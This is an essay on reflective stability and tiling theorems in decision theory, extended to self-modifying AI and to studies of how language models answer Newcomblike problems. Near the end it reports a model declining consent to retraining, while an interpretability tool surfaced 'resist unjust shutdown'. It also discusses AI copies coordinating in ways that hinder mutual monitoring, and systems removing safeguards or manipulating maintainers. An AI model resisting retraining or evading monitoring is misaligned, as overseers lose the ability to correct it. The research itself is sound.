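The theorem is that under policy fairness, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. To prove it, let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no edits, so the effective policy of eff(π) is eff(π) itself. The two policies therefore have the same effective behaviour and, by policy fairness, the same expected utility. UDT1.1 compares all policies, including eff(π), so for every policy that modifies the agent, it has one that doesn't and is just as good.

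In counterfactual mugging with a $10 payment and a $100 reward, an agent that edits its code at 7am can expect $45, and so can one that pretends to edit while planning to pay. If a real or pretend edit costs $1, both options are worth $44, so planning to pay without doing either is better, at $45. A causal agent cannot get the $45 this way, because it foresees that without a real edit it will refuse to pay if the coin lands heads.

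Policy fairness excludes an Omega that rewards only agents that have actually rewritten themselves, and an environment that punishes programs for the language they are written in. The same kind of restriction was needed to exclude the mind police. Without such a restriction, no theorem of this kind could hold, because the environment could punish any agent that stayed the same.

The theorem establishes stability only in the weak sense. Under policy fairness, UDT1.1 would be indifferent between keeping itself and handing over to a lookup table that lists every act UDT1.1 would choose. Its way of choosing might therefore change even though its behaviour would stay the same.

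Demski and colleagues raise a different objection, that UDT1.1 settles its whole policy in a single calculation and so has no later decision to trust. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises, so they want a theorem that meets what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the *Vingean Principle*, which says that an agent must be able to trust a later self whose actions it cannot yet predict.

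### Why UDT1.0 needs more

UDT1.0 chooses one act at a time, which makes it look more suitable. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the game with the red and blue cards, and that gives it a reason to change.

Demski and colleagues describe an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice. After the first press, the experimenter erases the agent's memory of it and tells the agent that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If at each press it thinks there is a 20% chance that it presses green the other time, pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red twice and gets $5. It would choose green only if it put the chance above one third.

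Suppose that at the first press the agent can also edit its rule for the second. Pressing green and making itself press green again is worth $10, so UDT1.0 strictly prefers the edit. The problem arises only because the agent knows which press it is making. If it couldn't tell the two presses apart, one rule would cover both, and UDT1.0 would choose green.

Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming *policy coordination*, which means that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each of its acts, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the act the agent actually takes. The button game violates this assumption because always pressing green is better overall ($10 against $5), but pressing green looks worse at each press ($2 against $4).

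With policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. If it did, its actual policy would include that act. The effective version of the policy would be just as good overall, so by policy coordination the lookalike would seem at least as good as the real edit, which contradicts that preference. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result either, because the agent trusts itself only under a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good.

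### Trusting a choice one cannot predict

Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own procedure. It reaches the same conclusion about UDT1.0 from five assumptions.

- *Limited self-modification:* each edit changes exactly one act, for some other observation, and cannot install a further edit.
- *Fine-grained fairness:* an edit is worth as much as its lookalike would be if the agent were going to perform the forced act anyway.
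- *Faith in joint argmax:* consider the best pair of acts, one for now and one for later. The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later half to its own maximising procedure as it would by naming the act itself.
- *Action coordination:* the agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure:* the agent is certain that its later act will be whatever UDT1.0 selects.

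The proof compares an edit with the best the agent could do without one. Fine-grained fairness implies that the edit is worth the same as a particular pair of acts, the lookalike now and the forced act later, which can't be worth more than the best pair. The agent has faith that its procedure can supply the later act in the best pair, and it can conclude from the last two assumptions that UDT1.0 will do so. Choosing the first act of the best pair now is therefore worth at least as much as the edit.

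For example, an updateless borrower who could edit herself to repay the bank doesn't need to, because she knows that tomorrow she will do whatever her prior rates best. She can know this without having worked out that it means repaying. The theorem therefore meets the Vingean Principle, unlike the earlier two. It still doesn't cover the button game, because red looks best at each press even though pressing green both times is best.

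Demski and colleagues call their proofs sketches and have several doubts about this one. They consider the limits on self-modification severe. They expect that a better theorem could relax these limits but not remove them, because an agent can't learn whether a permanent change was good until it has seen all the consequences, which takes forever. The proof also has the agent calculate expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction, and the known framework for such reasoning is not practical to compute.

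They are most doubtful about faith in joint argmax. This assumption requires the agent to know how good its chosen act will be, or at least not underestimate it, even if it doesn't yet know which act it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean Principle after all, and it ignores the computational uncertainty of any real reasoner.

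### Later work on tiling

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note from after September 2025, tries to weaken this assumption. It first shows that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, its preference for editing itself is at most ε. It then shows that if the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the results, the average size of this preference falls towards zero under further conditions.

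One of these conditions is that the agent's present act is not evidence about its later one. The following payoffs from the note illustrate why this condition is needed.

| | Later act 1 | Later act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Act B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Act A yields 0.1 more than act B whatever happens later. But if the agent always follows A with act 2 and B with act 1, then A yields 0.2 and B yields 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own later act in place of the prediction.

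An agent doesn't need the condition if it commits to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, though less and less frequently. That commitment may be hard to keep. Everitt and colleagues observe that exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring. An agent that makes only one decision can't explore at all.

A falling average also doesn't rule out rare rounds in which the agent strongly prefers an edit, and the agent needs only one such round to make the edit. The damage is limited here because each edit changes a single act. The note leaves open what happens when a successor forms its beliefs separately instead of sharing the agent's.

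Other work studies agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes it difficult for such an agent to trust a successor that uses the same rules of proof. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) discusses a program that accepts successors it can prove safe, but fails to prove itself safe. After a small change, it trusts itself again. Demski and colleagues avoid the difficulty with Löb's theorem by having their agents reason with probabilities.

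In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also mentions a colleague's limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, he has since made perfecting decision theory a secondary priority and now studies when one bounded reasoner should trust another, given that both update on what they learn.

### Is son-of-CDT stable too?

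All three theorems show that updateless agents have no motive to change, but not that every other agent has one. The first proof can be adapted to show that son-of-CDT has no motive to change either, though this is an inference from the proof that Demski and colleagues do not state.

Son-of-CDT judges everything, including any further change to itself, by the causal counterfactual from the moment of the first rewrite. Suppose a causal version of policy fairness holds, meaning that this standard gives the same value to any two rules with the same effective behaviour. Then for every rule that includes a later edit, there is an equally good rule without edits, so Son-of-CDT never strictly prefers to modify itself again.

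The proof works because the agent compares whole policies by one standard, which never changes and depends only on effective behaviour. The standard can use causal, evidential or logical counterfactuals, and it doesn't have to be sensible. An agent that ranked policies by how often they pressed green buttons would also pass the test.

Published remarks support this conclusion but don't prove it. According to Arbital, every descendant of son-of-CDT keeps the same special moment. Yudkowsky has described son-of-CDT as reflectively consistent and has said that decision theory has several fixed points, or procedures that would reproduce themselves. In his view, even son-of-CDT's weakness in the ultimatum game is stable and passes to its descendants.

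One critic doubted that son-of-CDT is a definite procedure, because what a causal agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects. The objection is fair if some adversaries reward particular ways of thinking. If Omega paid only agents that chose alphabetically, for example, a causal agent might build one. But policy fairness excludes such adversaries, and the theorems for updateless agents also fail without that assumption.

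A causal agent also seems to arrive at a different stable procedure depending on when it first rewrites itself. An agent that rewrote itself at 7am and one that did so at 9am respond differently to a scan at 8am. Each would expect to lose money by adopting the other's rule, so neither has a reason to switch.

### Other ways to pass or fail

Choosing whole policies does not make an agent stable if the standard it judges them by changes. Demski's eventual learner ranks policies in week t by the beliefs it had in week t/10. Suppose Omega tossed its coin once, and the agent learned in week 2 that the toss had gone against it. In week 10 the agent still judges by its beliefs from week 1, so it values a policy of paying $100 at $4,950 for each week in which it pays. But it can foresee that from week 20 it will judge by beliefs that include the result of the toss, and will stop paying. By its standard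 in week 10 that is a loss, so it has a motive to edit itself to keep paying. An agent that gradually learns from evidence may therefore be less stable than one that never revises a bad prior.

Conversely, an agent can sometimes decide case by case and remain stable even when others predict it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a causal agent in counterfactual mugging could think it might be Omega's simulation. If it also cares about the real agent, it already pays on heads, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself. They do not draw this conclusion about stability, and it holds only if the agent has settled on the best policy. An absent-minded driver who has settled on a worse plan would still pay for a device to change it.

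Stability therefore counts against ordinary CDT when the agent expects predictors that it can still influence, but it does not favor full updatelessness over son-of-CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* objects that son-of-CDT pays the retro blackmailer. This objection does not concern stability, because a son-of-CDT agent cannot recognize paying as a fault in its own procedure. Someone has to judge the two procedures from outside, and must first decide whether results that an agent could not cause should count in its favor.

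## What this means for AI systems that can change themselves

For an AI system, the outside judges are its designers. They choose the procedure it starts with and may have no chance to correct it once the system can rewrite itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* argues that designers should understand that procedure in theory and not rely on tests alone. It cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. On a simulated circuit board, the algorithm would have produced an oscillator, but on real hardware it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests can also mislead when a system modifies itself, because the program that acts may no longer be the one that passed them.

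### Leaving the choice to the system

Soares and Fallenstein argue that designers can't start an intelligent system with just any reasonable decision procedure and rely on it to find a better one. The system has reasons to improve how it makes decisions, but it can judge improvements only by the standard it already has. It can learn to search faster or correct its own mistakes, and so get better at hitting its present target, but it has no reason to choose a better target because it uses the present one to judge what is better.

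A system that uses causal decision theory may understand every argument for one-boxing. But when it considers becoming updateless, it still treats the result of any earlier scan as fixed, so it expects to lose money by taking one box. More intelligence would speed up this calculation but wouldn't change what the system treats as fixed.

Giving the system the right goals doesn't solve the problem. A reader once asked Yudkowsky why anyone should worry about an AI system that modifies itself to achieve its goals better, if those goals don't conflict with ours. Soares and Fallenstein's argument suggests we should worry because a system with exactly the same goals as its designers could still lose $100 million to retro blackmail, which the designers would also count as a loss.

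The opposing view is that the starting procedure matters little because the system will soon replace it. Yudkowsky saw no point in working within classical causal decision theory when he didn't expect an AI to use it for more than 50 milliseconds. He pointed out that an AI could change its future self once and for all, even for problems it had never considered. But he also thought the replacement would treat Newcomblike problems from before the change differently from later ones, so the starting procedure would still have some effect.

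This view is right about most of what happens after the change. If a system rewrites itself within a second of starting, few people will have scanned it by then, and anyone who studies the new code will find something close to a policy-level agent. But rewriting itself quickly doesn't help the system against someone who has a copy of the original code. Developers often save earlier versions of a model, and when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), everyone who downloads them gets the original.

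Copies of a causal system that already exist when it gains the power to rewrite itself will still defect against each other if each cares only about its own payoff. Copies that want the same result for the world don't have this conflict, but they could still fail to coordinate.

Soares and Fallenstein's argument is also about an ideal causal agent, which knows the whole situation and evaluates every possible act. They call this agent impractical and use it as the ideal that a practical system would approximate. A real system might suspect that it is a simulation, or find the exception for old scans too much work to write, and so end up closer to full updatelessness than they predict. It might also bind itself before it has thought enough, and then its starting beliefs would have a lasting effect too.

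Soares and Fallenstein suggest an indirect approach in case nobody finds a satisfactory decision theory in time. Designers could have the system work out which decision theory humans would have wanted if they had had more time to think. The system would then have to follow human judgement instead of its own. But it would need some decision procedure to work this out, and the designers would have to trust that procedure to do it well. The designers would also have to settle what counts as one of the system's acts and what counts as an observation.

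### What designers would want to know

Designers often can't use tests to predict how a system that follows causal decision theory will behave after it modifies itself. In tests of Newcomb's problem, such a system takes both boxes every time, but once it has rewritten itself, it takes one box from any predictor that studies the new code.

Tests of an evidential system can mislead in a similar way. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call *evidential blackmail*, a system has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million because of a scandal at a company it has invested in. An honest researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or if there is a scandal and the system will refuse. He explains all this in the letter but doesn't say which of the two is true.

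Once the letter has arrived, paying would be good news, because it would mean that there is no scandal. An evidential agent therefore pays. As a policy, though, paying costs

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

on average. Refusing costs only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million, because an agent that refuses gets the letter only when there really is a scandal. If an evidential agent could bind itself before the researcher looked into the matter, it would commit to refusing. Testers who had watched it pay would then make the wrong prediction.

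A system's testers can also be its predictors. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy. A causal system defects if the programmers examined it before it had a chance to rewrite itself. If they will examine it afterwards and act on what they find, it has a reason to make itself cooperate first.

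The other concern is whether safeguards will stay in place. Demski and colleagues want assurance that a system will have no motive to remove its safeguards, either by changing itself or by manipulating the people who maintain them. In their sense of trust, one decision-maker would not want to modify another even if it could. They apply this idea to four relations.

| Who trusts whom | What trust would mean | Why it matters |
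|---|---|---|
| AI to AI | A system doesn't want to change its later self | Desirable properties last |
| Agent to agent | An agent of any kind doesn't want to change how it will decide | This is a test of rationality, which CDT fails in Newcomb's problem |
| Human to AI | People have no cause to wish that the system decided differently | This is one version of the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that people can justifiably rely on |
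| AI to human | The system is content to let people pursue their own actions | People can correct the system or shut it down without interference |

These forms of trust don't always occur together. A system with harmful goals might trust its later self completely, and would then have a reason to stop people from changing it.

Demski and colleagues also doubt that a safeguard will usually last by itself. A rule against deceiving operators, for example, lasts only if the parts of the system that interpret and apply it last too. Trust is also relative to a particular set of possible modifications. A system might not choose to edit its own code but still leave the rule out of a successor. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice on any of the four relations.

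Designers might not want a system that coordinates well with its copies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its AI models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, notes that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate among themselves without interacting directly. That could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. The same inclination might also make it easier for other agents to cooperate with these models.

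### How language models answer Newcomblike problems

Most current evidence comes from asking language models what they would do. Oesterheld and his co-authors published a dataset of Newcomblike questions in 2024, now known as DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, of which 407 test understanding, for instance of what CDT recommends in a given case, and 130 are about the model's own view. In the original study, models that understood decision theory better also tended to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's.

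Anthropic found the same pattern in its recent models, and both scores rose when a model could use more computation to answer. In a later comparison of models from many companies, the correlation between the two scores was about 0.8. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause, though the companies' training texts may be part of it.

The models may be favouring functional decision theory (FDT) rather than EDT. Anthropic examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT and against CDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and against EDT, and it chose that answer ten times. FDT fits these choices better than either EDT or CDT does. However, Anthropic had no expert labels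 for what FDT recommends, so the count relies on the model's own reading of each case.

One of the 12 was evidential blackmail. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it had recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recalled that they argue for refusing. Its answer may therefore reflect what it had read and which answer it thought was expected. Anthropic says the model's awareness of being tested may have affected the result. The dataset also has only a few questions, such as evidential blackmail and counterfactual mugging, that separate an evidential agent from an updateless one, so it provides little evidence about whether a model chooses acts or policies.

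Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers about decision theory. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 which decision theory is correct, it named functional decision theory all 100 times. In a separate informal test, it took both boxes in Newcomb's problem until the prompt included an instruction to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma instead of asking for their opinions. Before choosing, each model read a score for how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each score. When they ran the game without mentioning similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, an older model that cooperated on some runs and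 defected on others at every similarity score.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Each reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player's choice as out of its control, as a causal theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten games at 80% but in none at 100%.

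The similarity score at which a model should switch from defecting to cooperating depends on what the score means. The models most often assumed that, with a score of x, the other player would match their act with probability x and otherwise defect. Under the payoffs used earlier (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for betraying a cooperator and 0 for being betrayed), cooperating is then worth 2x and defecting is worth 1, so an agent that takes the correlation into account should cooperate when x is above 50%. In a few answers, the models assumed that a player who didn't match would do the *opposite*, which gives the 75% threshold calculated earlier.

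The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues used a second language model to classify the reasoning, and it found frequent appeals to the player's own payoff and few to the common good. As the similarity score rose, more answers included the argument that similar reasoners would make the same choice. But Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, and some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. The models' cooperation therefore doesn't always reflect a careful estimate of how closely the other player's choice is linked to theirs.

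### What training can change

For now, the developer usually makes the changes to a language model, by training it further. Training doesn't necessarily change the model in the way the model would choose. Researchers showed this by training Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. They sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

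Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperating answer then meets 11 cooperators and four defectors and scores (11 − 4)/15, or about 0.47. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and three defectors and scores 24/15, or 1.6. Training therefore makes defection more likely, even though a group gets 1 if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects. A causal agent that expected somebody to copy it would instead rewrite itself toward cooperation.

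The training rewarded only choices in the games, but it also changed the model's stated views. After training, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 questions about its own view, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and two moved the other way. A model's answers before a modification can therefore be a poor guide to its answers afterwards. However, the researchers designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

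A model's statements about being modified may not be conclusive either. In one simulated session, an investigator asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining that would stop it from setting aside its safety dispositions. It calmly declined and said it wouldn't sabotage the process. But an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced more hostile phrases, including "resist unjust shutdown". Anthropic warns that the tool can invent content, and found no serious resistance or sabotage in the model's behaviour.

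None of these studies tests how a model would rewrite its own decision procedure, and a model's stated answers can't show this. A direct test could let a system pay to edit the instructions its successor will follow in a Newcomblike game. In one version, the predictor would read the edited instructions. In the other, it would use a copy of the system saved before the edit to predict how the system would use its chance to edit. A system that reasons causally should pay for the edit only in the first version, while one that counts its logical link to the saved copy would choose one-boxing instructions in both. A model that recommends two-boxing when answering a questionnaire might choose the same for its successor, or it might pay to make its successor one-box.
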